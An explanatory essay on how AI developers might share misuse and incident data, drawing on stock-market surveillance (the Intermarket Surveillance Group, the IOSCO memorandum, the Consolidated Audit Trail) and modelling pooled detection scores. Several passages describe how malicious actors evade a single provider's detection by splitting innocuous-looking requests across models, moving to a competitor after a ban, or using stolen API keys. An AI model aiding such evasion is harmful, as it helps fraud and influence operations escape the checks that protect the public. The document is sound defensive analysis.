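# Information sharing among AI developers to detect misuse and incidents, and what market surveillance teaches about it

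## What a single exchange or AI provider cannot see

Information sharing among AI developers is the ongoing, usually voluntary exchange of what they learn about misuse of their models and incidents involving those models. It is meant to catch problems that no company could recognise from its own records alone. Six large AI companies do some of this through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum (FMF).

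Stock exchanges faced a similar problem decades earlier. A trader can push a price up in one market and collect the profit in another, so the staff of each market see only part of the scheme. Exchanges and their regulators responded by sharing data, at first on request through an international body called the Intermarket Surveillance Group (ISG), and later, in the United States, through a common database called the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). This is the closest large-scale precedent for the information sharing that AI companies are now attempting.

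### Who watches a stock market

A venue is a market where people trade securities (such as shares) or derivatives (contracts whose value depends on the price of something else). Most investors send their orders to a venue through a broker. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) is the US government regulator of securities markets, but much of the daily policing falls to self-regulatory organisations (SROs), private bodies that the law requires to supervise their own members. Every national securities exchange is an SRO, and so is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry-funded body that oversees brokers.

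A broker knows who its customers are and sees the orders they place through it, but nothing they do through another broker. An exchange sees every order that reaches it, but usually with only the broker's name attached, not the customer's. Shares in a single company trade on many exchanges and on trading centres that are not exchanges. According to the SEC's *Staff Paper on Cross-Market Regulatory Coordination* (2020), each exchange monitors activity on its own market in real time. FINRA had a much wider view because exchanges hired it to do surveillance for them. Its cross-market programme covered all US share trading and about 45% of the volume in options contracts.

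### Two trades that look ordinary

A scheme split between two exchanges can escape notice at both, as in this example with invented numbers. A share trades at $50.00 on a stock exchange, and an options exchange lists call options on it. Each contract gives its holder the right to buy 100 shares at a fixed price until a fixed date. A trader buys 1,000 contracts, paying $2.00 for each share they cover. Over the next ten minutes, the same trader buys 20,000 shares in a quiet market at an average of $50.25, driving the price up to $50.50. This makes the options more valuable, and the trader sells them at $2.25 per share, gaining 25 cents on each of 100,000 shares, or $25,000. The trader then sells the 20,000 shares. With the buying over, the price falls and they sell for an average of $49.95, a loss of 30 cents each, or $6,000, which leaves the trader with a profit of $19,000.

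The staff of the stock exchange see someone who bought at a bad moment and lost $6,000, which happens often. The staff of the options exchange see someone who bought calls shortly before the share rose and sold them on the rise, which is what every buyer of calls hopes to do. They can look up the share price, which is public, but not who moved it. The loss makes sense only when someone compares it with the gain and sees that it was the cost of producing that gain. This is cross-market manipulation, a scheme whose parts the trader carries out across two or more venues or related products.

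Real cases look much like this. The SEC's *Complaint* (2017) against Avalon FA, a day-trading firm, and its New York broker, Lek Securities, describes one afternoon's trading in shares of Deckers Outdoor Corporation. On October 3, 2014, Avalon bought 32,549 shares in under nine minutes. Its purchases made up about 70% of trading in the stock during that time, and the price rose 0.82%. A rising share price makes put options cheaper, because a put is a right to sell at a fixed price. Avalon immediately bought 951 put contracts covering 95,100 shares, nearly three times as many as it held. It then sold its shares, which pushed the share price down and the price of the puts back up. By the SEC's figures, Avalon lost $29,707 on the shares and made $54,640 on the puts, for a net gain of $24,933. The SEC alleged more than 600 such episodes between August 2012 and December 2015.

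In 2019 a jury found Avalon and its two principals liable for cross-market manipulation and for a separate scheme that used fake orders. In June 2022 an appeals court upheld the judgment, which included a $7.5 million penalty for each defendant (SEC, 2022).

Unlike in the textbook example, both halves of the trading passed through Lek, so the broker could see the whole scheme. The SEC alleged that Lek's chief executive watched it happen and approved it. (Lek and its chief executive settled before the trial.) FINRA staff also questioned the trading within a week of its start, but it went on for three years. According to the complaint, the traders ran the scheme through a different broker for a time. That broker recognised the manipulation and objected, but this achieved little because Lek would still take the business, and the traders went back there.

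Regulators have long treated manipulation across several markets as common. The International Organization of Securities Commissions, the association of the world's market regulators, observed in *Investigating and Prosecuting Market Manipulation* (2000) that many manipulation cases involve two or more markets, and that the growth of derivatives gives people more reason to rig the price of the underlying asset. FINRA's *Manipulative Trading* guidance still advises brokers to look for customers who move a share's price to profit on a related option. Some manipulators also split their trading to hide it. When FINRA began sending brokers monthly reports on suspicious trading patterns, its head of market regulation, Tom Gira, explained that manipulators try to "mask their activity by trading across multiple markets or firms", which any single firm may find hard to detect.

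### Developers, hosts and resellers

An AI provider is any company that gives others access to a model, whether or not it built the model. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build models and sell access to them through chat services like ChatGPT or through an API, which lets a customer's software send requests to the model. Cloud hosts rent out computers in data centres, and some also offer other companies' models ready to use. Resellers buy access and pass it on, often inside their own products.

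On its own service, a developer can see prompts, the model's answers, account details, payments and when users are active. Investigators combine these with evidence from outside. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a case in which an email address used to register a ChatGPT account had reportedly also sent phishing messages. Anthropic's investigators, according to its *Threat Intelligence* page, use their own detection tools, tips from partners and public sources. When they confirm misuse, they ban the accounts, which cuts off access only to Claude, Anthropic's model.

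How much a cloud host can see depends on what it sells. A host that rents out only computing power sees rather little of the content. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Governing Through the Cloud* that such companies have at least billing information and basic technical data on how customers use the hardware. A host can probably use these to tell whether a customer is training a large model or running one, and how much computing power it takes. It could not check finer details, such as which data the customer trained on, without direct access to the customer's code and data.

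If the host offers ready-made models, it may instead hold the prompts while the model's developer does not. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, offers models from several developers through Amazon Bedrock, and it keeps the prompts and outputs of some of them for up to 30 days to check for abuse. AWS does not share this data with the outside developers, according to its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* page, and certain business customers are exempt from the storage until the end of 2026. A developer whose model runs on both its own service and Bedrock can therefore read only the prompts sent through its own service. If users reach the model through a reseller, the developer may see one large customer instead of thousands of people, much as an exchange sees a broker.

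Cross-provider misuse is harmful use of AI that one actor or a coordinated group spreads over several providers. One way to do this is to divide the work. Someone planning a fraud might have one provider's model write a polite email in Japanese, a second debug a script that collects addresses from websites, and a third design a login page. Students and office workers make the same requests every day, so each request, like the $6,000 loss on shares, looks ordinary on its own. In the cyber operations that OpenAI described in 2025, its models refused openly malicious requests, but the actors mostly made requests that were harmless in themselves and probably used the results elsewhere.

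An actor can also move between providers. If one provider bans it, it can open an account with a competitor, which sees only a new customer with no history. In 2025, Anthropic exposed an influence operation, and OpenAI's investigators used Anthropic's published report to link the operation to an actor whose work they had disrupted the year before. The actor may have switched services after a ban, but the evidence would look the same if it had used both from the start. In February 2026, OpenAI warned in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) that threat actors may use different models at different points in their work.

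OpenAI's report *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a case that shows a limit to what sharing could do. A user whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against the Japanese prime minister, and the model refused. The user later asked ChatGPT to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without it. By the user's own description, the wider effort used Chinese models that the operators ran on their own machines. When operators run models this way, no second provider has a log to compare with OpenAI's.

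### An illustration of pooling, with invented numbers

To estimate how much several providers would gain by combining the logs they hold, suppose that 100 people among 10 million are misusers, and that all 10 million have an account at each of four providers. Each provider automatically gives every account a suspicion score. An innocent person's score is a random draw from the standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). A misuser's score is drawn the same way, with 1.5 added. All the draws are independent, and a provider raises an alarm when a score exceeds 3.

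Take the providers separately first. An innocent person's score passes 3 with probability 0.00135. A misuser's score passes 3 whenever the noise exceeds 1.5, which has probability 0.067. With four providers there are four chances to trip an alarm:

- for a misuser, 1 − (1 − 0.067)⁴ ≈ 0.24, so the providers catch about 24 of the 100;
- for an innocent person, 1 − (1 − 0.00135)⁴ ≈ 0.0054, so they flag about 54,000 innocent people.

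Suppose the providers add each person's four scores and divide the total by 2. The division brings the standard deviation of the noise back to 1, so an alarm at 3 flags innocent people at the same rate as a single provider's alarm did, which is about 13,500 of them. A misuser's four shifts of 1.5 add up to 6, and dividing by 2 gives an average score of 3. This equals the alarm threshold, so the pooled check catches 50 of the misusers.

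Part of this improvement comes from having one alarm instead of four. For a fairer comparison, the separate providers can each raise their alarm threshold to 3.4, so that together they flag only as many innocent people as the pooled alarm does.

| Method | Misusers caught, of 100 | Innocent people flagged | Misusers as a share of all flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four separate alarms at 3 | 24 | about 54,000 | 0.04% |
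| Four separate alarms at 3.4 | 11 | about 13,500 | 0.08% |
| One pooled alarm at 3 | 50 | about 13,500 | 0.37% |

At the same cost to innocent people, then, pooling catches between four and five times as many misusers.

The general rule behind the numbers is short. Let n providers each produce a score whose noise has standard deviation σ, and let misuse raise every score by μ. The detectability of misuse at one provider is the ratio d = μ/σ, the size of the signal measured against the noise. When the providers add their scores, the signals add up to nμ. The noise grows more slowly, because independent errors partly cancel: their variances add, to nσ², so the standard deviation of the sum is σ√n. The pooled detectability is

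nμ / (σ√n) = √n × d.

Adding the scores from four providers doubles detectability compared with one provider, and adding the scores from sixteen quadruples it. Under these assumptions, no other way of combining the scores would do better, because their sum contains all the information they hold about guilt.

This result depends heavily on its assumptions, above all that the providers know which four accounts belong to the same person. If they mistakenly add one misuser's score to the scores of three strangers, the shift of 1.5 shrinks to 0.75 after rescaling, and the alarm catches about one such misuser in a hundred. To link accounts correctly, providers need indicators, pieces of data such as an address or a payment detail that help another firm recognise the same actor. Even a perfect match between accounts may identify the wrong person, because the account may belong to a victim whose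 API key, the code that identifies a paying customer's software, was stolen. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole such keys for AI services and used one of them for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

When an actor stays with a single provider, the other three scores add only noise. The pooled alarm again catches about one in a hundred, while the separate alarms at 3.4 would catch about three. Simply adding the scores helps against people who spread their activity across providers but slightly hurts against those who don't, so providers have a reason to keep their own alarms running alongside any shared one.

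The errors in different providers' scores are probably not independent either. A security researcher who asks every model about malware will look suspicious to every provider, so adding up four scores does not cancel the error. If the noise in any two providers' scores has a correlation of ρ, pooling n providers improves detectability by a factor of √(n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)) instead of √n. With a correlation of 0.5, the factor for four providers is only 1.26, and the pooled alarm catches 13 or 14 misusers instead of the 50 it would catch if the noise were independent. Adding more providers at that correlation could not raise the factor above 1.41.

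### Why an alert justifies an inquiry and not a ban

Even when every assumption holds, fewer than 0.4% of the people whom the pooled alarm flags are misusers, as the last column of the table shows. A misuser is about 370 times as likely to trip the alarm as an innocent person (a probability of 0.5 against 0.00135). But there are about 100,000 innocent people for every misuser, so the alarm still flags about 270 innocent people for each misuser it catches.

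A stricter alarm would not solve this. For half of the flagged people to be misusers, the providers would have to raise the pooled alarm threshold to about 5.1, which would catch only two of the 100 misusers. The result depends on how rare misuse is, and 100 in 10 million is only an assumption. If misusers were a hundred times as common, about 27% of the people flagged at the original threshold would be misusers, which is far better but still a poor basis for punishing anyone.

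If investigators examined the flagged accounts with a second test, independent of the first and just as good, the odds would improve by another factor of 370, to slightly better than even. It is feasible to examine 13,500 people this way, but not 10 million. Similarly, FINRA's reports to brokers flag potential problems for review and are not findings that anyone broke a rule. The broker is supposed to look into the trading, and FINRA investigates in parallel.

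The case for an inquiry is, if anything, stronger for AI providers, because a shared ban does more damage than a single one. Someone whom one company bans by mistake can use another company's service while they appeal. If four companies automatically banned everyone flagged by the pooled alarm, about 13,500 innocent people would lose all four services at once, to stop 50 misusers.

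## How exchanges ask one another for information

When an alert leads to an inquiry, an exchange's staff soon need records that others hold. Exchanges have had a standing arrangement for requesting such records since 1981.

In the earlier example, a trader buys call options, pushes up the share price and loses $6,000 on the shares. Software at the options exchange might flag the 1,000 contracts because someone bought them just before the share price jumped. The exchange's staff can see which broker sent the order, so they ask the broker who the customer was. The broker replies in a standard format called a blue sheet. The staff then write to the stock exchange, explain what they suspect, and ask who bought the shares in those ten minutes. The stock exchange sends its trading records, which list more brokers. A second round of blue sheets identifies the same customer, and only then can anyone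 compare the loss on the shares with the gain on the options.

The exchange can discipline a member broker that took part. The customer is usually not a member, so the exchange refers that part of the case to the SEC, which can sue. The staff may use the stock exchange's records only for regulation. Exchanges compete for business, and few would open their records to a rival without that restriction.

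### How the exchanges took over the SEC's project

The arrangement began as an alternative to something more ambitious. In 1978 the SEC reviewed how well the exchanges policed their own markets and found that they did it poorly. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE), which then handled 84% of US securities trading by value, had no routine, automated way to identify who had taken part in each trade. The Midwest Stock Exchange had detected many suspicious trades but kept no record of whether anyone had investigated them. The SEC also found that it depended on the exchanges for even basic information. *Surveillance Games* (Kellerman, 2020) reconstructs what followed, largely from the NYSE's private archive.

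The SEC decided to build its own Market Oversight and Surveillance System (MOSS), which would collect data from all the stock and options exchanges and search it for suspicious patterns. By February 1981 a pilot covered 670 stocks and 20 option classes (a class is all the options on one underlying asset) and ran 13 algorithms. One looked for unusual swings in a stock's price, and another for stocks in which a small group did an unusually large part of the trading. The full system was to cover 6,500 stocks and 274 option classes. The SEC spent $1.76 million on MOSS in the 1981 fiscal year, and a courier carried some of the data to Washington every day.

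A quarter of the pilot's alerts concerned activity that no single SRO had identified, which suggests that combining the exchanges' data turned up leads that separate surveillance had not. An alert doesn't prove a violation, so this figure doesn't measure how much manipulation the exchanges were missing.

The NYSE wanted to keep the job of watching its own market. Its staff drafted sceptical questions about MOSS, and its representative spoke to four congressmen just before a budget hearing in March 1980. Several of the questions then came up almost word for word, at the hearing or in a senator's letter to the SEC. They included whether MOSS would duplicate the exchanges' own work, who would pay for it, and whether it could grow into an electronic marketplace that competed with them. Congress still authorised three years of funding that October, but required a progress report every six months.

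In early 1981 the exchanges and the brokers' trade association formed the ISG, and in August it offered to take over the project. John Shad, the SEC's new chairman, agreed. In May 2026 the head of the SEC's trading and markets division told the ISG's annual conference a friendly version of this story, in which Shad thoroughly reviewed the project and weighed the merits of self-regulation. The memos that Kellerman found are less flattering. One SEC employee suggested that Shad did not want to have to explain in public why the SEC had missed something despite having its own system. Others complained that the ISG's data-processing staff had met once in seven months. The NYSE planned to create an audit trail by having brokers throw their paper trade tickets into a bin on the trading floor, for someone to sort and share later. SEC staff warned in a memo that under this plan "most suspicious trading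 would never be observed and would never be investigated".

Kellerman blames the NYSE's dominance for the outcome, since an exchange with a near-monopoly had nothing to gain from letting the SEC watch its market directly. But the Reagan administration was also hostile to regulation, and Kellerman concedes that one case is not enough to separate the two explanations.

### What members of the ISG agree to

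The Intermarket Surveillance Group (ISG) began as a US group, admitted futures exchanges and foreign organisations as affiliates in 1990, and gave them equal standing in 2008. According to the ISG, membership is open to authorised market operators in jurisdictions that the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO) recognises. Applicants need rules designed to detect and deter abuse, and the ability to share regulatory information with other members. No regulator supervises the ISG, and a committee of its members decides on applications without needing outside approval.

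Members of the Intermarket Surveillance Group (ISG) sign a written agreement to share information required for regulatory purposes. They share it only when another member asks and has a need for it, keep it strictly confidential, and use it only for regulation. US members also routinely exchange trading data electronically. SEC staff noted in 2020 that the exchanges already used combined records of options and stock trading through the ISG, before the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) gave them all a fuller database.

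The ISG has no permanent secretariat, and its fees mainly pay for a web portal and two meetings a year. Kellerman's interviewees said surveillance staff mostly compare methods at these meetings. The meetings probably help with investigations too, because people who have met may find it easier to call each other about a suspicious trade. The interviewees also agreed that the ISG does not itself watch trading across markets; it helps once an exchange suspects something.

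### Dividing the work among US exchanges

A broker may belong to a dozen exchanges, each with a duty to police it. Unless the exchanges divide the work, they could all investigate the same trade. US self-regulatory organisations (SROs) divide it in two main ways, which SEC staff described in 2020.

Under Rule 17d-2, which the SEC adopted in 1976, SROs can propose a plan that assigns responsibility for the brokers they have in common. The SEC invites public comment and can then declare the plan effective, which ends an SRO's legal responsibility for any task it has handed over. One such plan has FINRA enforce common insider-trading rules for shares. Another assigns each broker that belongs to several options exchanges to a single SRO, which takes responsibility for certain kinds of surveillance.

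A regulatory services agreement is a contract in which one SRO pays another to do surveillance, investigations or disciplinary work. The paying exchange remains legally responsible and must oversee the SRO it hired. SROs generally do not publish these contracts. The agreements can cover cases that a plan does not, such as insider trading by a FINRA member that does not belong to the exchange concerned. FINRA relies on both plans and agreements to monitor the whole share market.

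The CAT made it more likely that several SROs would investigate the same suspicious trade, because they would all have the same data. In 2020, US members of the ISG therefore set up a Cross-Market Regulation Working Group, a voluntary forum where their staff can discuss current surveillance and investigations. FINRA's notice announcing the group, *Cross-Market Regulation Working Group* (2020), lists 24 participating SROs, which belong to only eight organisations or corporate families. Brokers that receive overlapping requests can complain to a dedicated email address.

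### Requests that cross a border

An exchange can ask a foreign exchange for trading records, but it cannot force a foreign bank to reveal who owns an account. That usually takes a government regulator, and regulators help each other under IOSCO's *Multilateral Memorandum of Understanding Concerning Consultation and Cooperation* (2002). Unlike the ISG's agreement, the memorandum is public and sets out a detailed procedure.

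The regulator that wants help writes to its counterpart, setting out the facts, the laws that someone may have broken, what it needs and why, and anything it knows about who holds the records. The other regulator then supplies what it has on file and compels others to produce the rest. It can obtain enough to reconstruct the trades: times, prices, amounts, the broker and account holder, the person who really owns or controls the account, and the money that moved in and out. It may also take statements from witnesses.

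The regulator that receives this material can use it for the purpose it stated and for closely related ones, such as a prosecution. It must ask permission to use it for anything else. It may give the information to an SRO, but only after making sure the SRO will keep it confidential and not use it for competitive advantage.

A regulator can refuse to help if doing so would break its own country's law, if the request does not follow the memorandum, or on grounds of public or essential national interest. It can also generally refuse if its country has already begun a criminal case against the same people on the same facts, or has already punished them. It cannot refuse just because the conduct would be legal in its own country.

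These agreements are not legally binding. Michael Mann, the SEC's first director of international affairs, said that no one would spend a career litigating them in The Hague, and that they do not work unless both sides respond quickly. IOSCO compensates by being strict about who joins. Applicants must cite the laws that let them obtain and share the records, and teams from other regulators check their answers. IOSCO can also remove a signatory that becomes unwilling or unable to cooperate.

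Regulators exchanged information under the memorandum 56 times in 2003 and 5,532 times in 2021, according to Mondo Visione's *The IOSCO MMoU*. Part of that rise reflects new signatories, of which IOSCO counted 131 in its work programme for 2026. The figures do not show how many requests led to a successful case. In 2017 IOSCO approved an enhanced version that also covers telephone and internet records and auditors' working papers, according to *IOSCO EMMOU*, a summary by Hong Kong's securities regulator, the SFC. Far fewer regulators have signed this version. Three joined the 27 existing signatories in May 2025, according to Securities Commission Malaysia's *SC Signs IOSCO’s Enhanced Multilateral MOU for Greater Cross-Border Assistance*.

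### Sharing as the price of listing a bitcoin fund

The SEC has also used its control over new products to make exchanges share information. Before an exchange lists a new kind of fund, it has to show that its rules are designed to prevent fraud and manipulation. If the fund's value depends on something that people trade elsewhere, the SEC has long looked for a surveillance-sharing agreement, which lets the listing exchange obtain trading information from the other market. The SEC treats two members of the ISG as having such an agreement.

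When the SEC approved a silver fund in 2006, no information-sharing agreement was possible with the dealers who traded the metal itself. The SEC instead accepted an agreement with an exchange for silver futures, which are contracts to buy or sell at a set price on a later date. Companies that wanted to launch funds holding bitcoin tried the same approach, pointing to the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), a regulated ISG member where people trade bitcoin futures.

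For years, every application to the SEC for a fund holding bitcoin itself failed the same test, according to Steptoe's *What Does the BTC ETP Approval Mean for the SEC's Regulatory Approach*. The SEC required an information-sharing agreement with a regulated market of "significant size". Roughly, this meant that someone manipulating the fund would probably also have to trade on that market, in this case the CME, and that the fund was unlikely to become the main influence on prices there. Two applications for funds holding bitcoin futures passed the test.

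In August 2023 a federal appeals court ruled, in a case brought by the fund manager Grayscale, that the SEC had not explained why surveillance by the CME was enough for funds that held bitcoin futures but not for funds that held bitcoin. Both kinds of fund relied on the same surveillance, and the price of bitcoin futures closely follows the price of bitcoin.

The SEC relented in January 2024 and approved a group of bitcoin funds at the same time, without conceding that the CME was a market of significant size. In its approval order, *Self-Regulatory Organizations; NYSE Arca, Inc.; The Nasdaq Stock Market LLC* (2024), the SEC reasoned that the CME can be expected to detect misconduct on its own market, but will not necessarily notice misconduct elsewhere unless it also affects bitcoin futures. So the SEC checked whether the prices of bitcoin and CME bitcoin futures move together, and found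 that they had been highly correlated for two and a half years. It took this as evidence that manipulation of bitcoin would probably show up at the CME too. As Fintech and Digital Assets' *SEC Issues Omnibus Approval for Spot Bitcoin Exchange-Traded Products* (2024) points out, this is very close to the old test without the size requirement.

The new test is weaker in one important case, when a manipulator trades only on a bitcoin platform. The CME's staff may see the futures price jump, but only the platform has a record of who caused it. Two of the three listing exchanges had proposed agreements with Coinbase, a large bitcoin platform, but the SEC did not base its approval on them, according to Katten's *See Spot Run*.

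In September 2025 the SEC went further and let exchanges list many commodity funds without seeking approval for each one. Under SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; The Nasdaq Stock Market LLC; Cboe BZX Exchange, Inc* (2025), a commodity qualifies if it meets any one of these conditions:

- it trades on a market that belongs to the ISG, and the listing exchange can get information about that trading;
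- futures on it have traded for at least six months on a regulated US futures exchange with which the listing exchange has a surveillance-sharing agreement, directly or through the ISG;
- an existing exchange-traded fund already has at least 40% of its value exposed to it.

The last condition requires no sharing agreement, and the SEC justified it mainly as fair treatment of competing funds. The other two conditions still require one, but nobody has to show, for each fund, that the shared information would reveal manipulation. The requirement is now easier to check, but the SEC learns less from it.

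### Whether sharing brings more trading

Exchanges might share information more willingly if doing so attracted business. In *Global Market Surveillance*, Cumming and Johan (2006) examined whether the scope of surveillance was related to trading activity. They sent questionnaires to the heads of surveillance in 75 jurisdictions and got 25 replies, 16 from exchanges and nine from securities commissions. They measured scope by how much of a list of manipulative practices each respondent's surveillance covered, both within a single market and across markets, products or borders.

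Single-market surveillance had almost no correlation with trading (0.13, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one), while cross-market surveillance had a correlation of 0.77. Cumming and Johan also found that cross-market surveillance was more effective where jurisdictions had arrangements to share information, and that securities commissions were more likely to share than exchanges were. They suggest that exchanges share less because they see each other as competitors.

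A correlation of 0.77 is unlikely to be a fluke, even in a sample this small, but it doesn't show what causes what. Investors may prefer markets where manipulators are more likely to get caught. But a busy exchange can afford a better surveillance department, and a rich country may have both heavy trading and good surveillance without either causing the other. Busy markets may also contain more manipulation for staff to find. Cumming and Johan expected causation to run in both directions.

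They tried to separate the effects with simultaneous equations, which estimate the influence of surveillance on trading and of trading on surveillance together. The positive relation remained. But the method works only if something changes surveillance without affecting trading in any other way, which is difficult to establish with data from 25 jurisdictions at a single point in time. Two-thirds of the jurisdictions contacted also never replied, and those with little to report may have been the least likely to respond. Better evidence would come from following exchanges before and after they joined a sharing arrangement and comparing them with similar exchanges that did not join.

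### Nobody asks without a suspicion

Sharing on request depends on someone first suspecting something. If the options exchange's software had not flagged the purchase of 1,000 contracts as unusual, neither exchange would have had reason to write to the other. Under the IOSCO memorandum, regulators also promise to volunteer information that may help their counterparts, but they must first recognise that it is relevant.

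How many misusers this misses depends on how strong a suspicion has to be. In the earlier illustration with four AI providers and 100 misusers among 10 million people, at least one provider raised an alarm at a score of 3 for only 24 of the misusers. If providers could ask each other only about those alarms, they would never ask about the other 76 misusers. Pooling everyone's scores would catch 50 of the 100.

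Suppose instead that a provider may ask about anyone who scores above 2. A misuser exceeds 2 at at least one of the four providers with probability 1 − (1 − 0.309)⁴ ≈ 0.77, and an innocent person with probability 1 − (1 − 0.0228)⁴ ≈ 0.088. The providers would then exchange scores on 77 misusers and about 880,000 innocent people. Applying the pooled alarm to just this group would catch about 49 misusers, nearly as many as full pooling, without sharing the scores of more than nine million other people.

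That result favors asking for information, but it depends on every misuser raising the score at every provider. The trader's $6,000 loss looks like any other bad trade, so no reasonable threshold would lead the stock exchange to ask about it.

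## How one database follows an order across venues

With a shared database, no one has to ask each exchange for its records. If the database holds stock and options exchange records that carry the same customer number, software can search for people who lost money on shares while gaining more on options, even if neither exchange suspected anything. In 2012 the SEC adopted Rule 613, which required the exchanges and FINRA to build such a database, the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), for US shares and listed options. In July 2024 they reported that it was fully in place.

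Each firm sees only part of what happens to an order and assigns its own number to it. Most of the CAT's design therefore consists of rules for linking the firms' records.

### The records of one order

Suppose a customer asks a broker to buy 1,000 shares of company XYZ. The broker sends an order for 600 to Exchange 1, which finds sellers for 500, and an order for 400 to Exchange 2, which finds sellers for 300. Five minutes later the customer cancels the rest. The broker and the two exchanges file twelve records, shown here in simplified form with invented numbers.

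| | Time | Firm | Event | Identifiers | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:00:00.000 | Broker | New order | order A1, account F77 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 10:00:00.020 | Broker | Route to Exchange 1 | order A1, route R1 | 600 |
| 3 | 10:00:00.020 | Broker | Route to Exchange 2 | order A1, route R2 | 400 |
| 4 | 10:00:00.021 | Exchange 1 | Order accepted | route R1, order X8 | 600 |
| 5 | 10:00:00.022 | Exchange 2 | Order accepted | route R2, order Y5 | 400 |
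| 6 | 10:00:00.025 | Exchange 1 | Trade | order X8 | 500 |
| 7 | 10:00:00.030 | Exchange 2 | Trade | order Y5 | 300 |
| 8 | 10:05:00.000 | Broker | Route cancelled | order A1, route R1 | 100 |
| 9 | 10:05:00.000 | Broker | Route cancelled | order A1, route R2 | 100 |
| 10 | 10:05:00.001 | Exchange 1 | Order cancelled | order X8 | 100 |
| 11 | 10:05:00.002 | Exchange 2 | Order cancelled | order Y5 | 100 |
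| 12 | 10:05:00.004 | Broker | Order cancelled | order A1 | 200 |

The rulebook for brokers, CAT NMS Plan's *CAT Reporting Technical Specifications for Industry Members* (2026), defines dozens of event types, including some for steps missing from this example, such as passing an order to another desk or changing its price. After the trade, the firm that places the 800 shares in the customer's account also files an allocation record, which it does not have to link to a particular order.

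### Joining the records

An investigator can trace the trade on Exchange 2 (record 7) back to the customer's account. The trade belongs to order Y5, which Exchange 2 accepted under route R2. The broker's record 3 has the same route number and links that route to order A1, and record 1 links A1 to account F77. FINRA CAT, the FINRA subsidiary that operates the database, links records this way for every order and puts one shared number, the CAT-Order-ID, on all the linked records.

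The route number alone would not be enough to identify the order, since another broker might also use R2 that day. For an order sent to an exchange, the software compares the date, the broker, the exchange, the stock symbol, the route number and the name of the connection that carried the order. The broker's route number has to match the exchange's exactly, except for leading zeros, which the software drops. CAT NMS Plan warns brokers that some exchanges' systems strip certain characters or spaces from order numbers. If the broker's report still contains those characters or spaces, the software will not link the two records, and the exchange's record will not be connected to a customer.

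Each exchange may assign the same broker a different code. So in records of orders passing between firms, the broker puts its industry registration number in front of the code, as in 123:ABC.

Customers have two identifiers. The broker gives each trading account a permanent code, F77 in the example, which must not be the customer's real account number. This code identifies the account only at that broker, so the CAT also needs a number that identifies the customer across brokers. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) explains that the broker's software converts the customer's social security or taxpayer number into a different value. The software sends only that value to a separate, secure part of the CAT, which converts it into a CAT Customer ID. The same taxpayer number produces the same customer ID at any broker, although the CAT never receives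 the taxpayer number itself.

This works less well for foreigners. If someone gives a passport to one broker and a national identity card to another, the CAT may treat them as two customers.

### When clocks disagree

Brokers must time-stamp electronic events to the millisecond or finer, and manual ones at least to the second. Because a precise timestamp can still be wrong, the CAT's rules also limit how far clocks may drift from official US time. Brokers' electronic systems must stay within 50 milliseconds, and exchanges within 100 microseconds (0.1 milliseconds). European rules also set a 100-microsecond limit for high-frequency trading firms.

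Suppose the broker's clock in the example runs 30 milliseconds fast, which the rules allow, and the exchange's clock is exactly right:

- The broker sends the order at 10:00:00.020 and stamps it 10:00:00.050.
- Exchange 1 accepts the order at 10:00:00.021 and stamps it 10:00:00.021.

By the recorded times, the exchange accepted the order 29 milliseconds before the broker sent it. If the true gap between two events is g, and the clocks recording the first and second events are fast by e₁ and e₂, the recorded gap is g + e₂ − e₁. Here the true gap is 1 millisecond, the broker's clock is 30 milliseconds fast and the exchange's clock is accurate, so the recorded gap is 1 + 0 − 30 = −29 milliseconds. The events are recorded in the wrong sequence whenever e₁ − e₂ is larger than g.

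An investigator can be sure which of two events came first only if the gap between their recorded times is larger than the two clocks' permitted errors added together. That total is 100 milliseconds for events at two brokers and 0.2 milliseconds for events at two exchanges.

The CAT can still join records despite such errors because it matches them by identifier, not by time. A route must come before its acceptance, even if the timestamps show otherwise. But identifiers don't show which of two unrelated orders came first, which matters if, for example, one broker may have traded ahead of another broker's large customer order. An error of 50 milliseconds makes no difference for the scheme in the earlier example, which took ten minutes.

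### Deadlines and errors

Brokers do not report to the CAT in real time. For a trade at 10:00 on a Monday in a week without holidays, the timetable is as follows (all times are New York time):

- By 8 a.m. on Tuesday, firms file their records.
- By noon on Tuesday, the CAT's operator tells them about errors.
- By 8 a.m. on Wednesday, regulators can see the raw data.
- By 8 a.m. on Thursday, firms must have corrected their errors.
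- By 8 a.m. on the following Tuesday, regulators have the corrected and linked data.

Exchanges still need their own real-time surveillance, because the CAT cannot help anyone stop a trade while it is happening.

The operator's software first checks each file's name, then whether the file is readable and comes from a firm with authority to submit it. Next it tests the individual fields, and finally it tries to link the records. Linking catches mistakes that the earlier checks cannot. If the broker types R7 instead of R1 in record 2, the record looks valid, but no exchange accepted an order under R7. The software can detect the error only because the broker and the exchange both report the handover.

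Some trading firms consider this double reporting wasteful. The SEC is preparing to restructure the CAT (Roland, 2026, *US SEC’s Consolidated Audit Trail faces overhaul, Atkins says*) and has asked whether a report from one side would be enough. Dropping the second report would reduce the number of records but also remove an independent check on those that remain.

The error rate for shares fell from 0.4606% in March 2026 to 0.1789% in June, while the rate for options rose from 0.1420% to 0.2010%, according to the April and July issues of CAT NMS Plan's *Monthly CAT Update Newsletter* (2026).

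These rates are low, but a single order produces many records. The broker in the example files six. If each had an independent 0.1789% chance of an error, about 1% of such orders would contain at least one. The rates also cover only errors that the software can detect. If a broker attaches an order to another customer's existing account by mistake, the record can pass every check.

The CAT takes in far more data than its designers expected. Their 2016 plan allowed for 58 billion records a day, or about 14.6 trillion a year. According to the SEC, the CAT took in 109 trillion events in 2022 and 154 trillion in 2024, or about 610 billion per trading day in 2024. Options quotes have grown especially fast. SEC staff counted a median of 8.8 billion a day in January 2017 and 243.8 billion in March 2025.

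### What regulators can search for

Staff at the SEC and the SROs can look up particular orders with an online search tool or write their own queries for larger searches. They can retrieve everything that happened to one order, all activity in one stock during a certain period or, if they have a specific regulatory purpose, one customer's trading across all brokers and exchanges.

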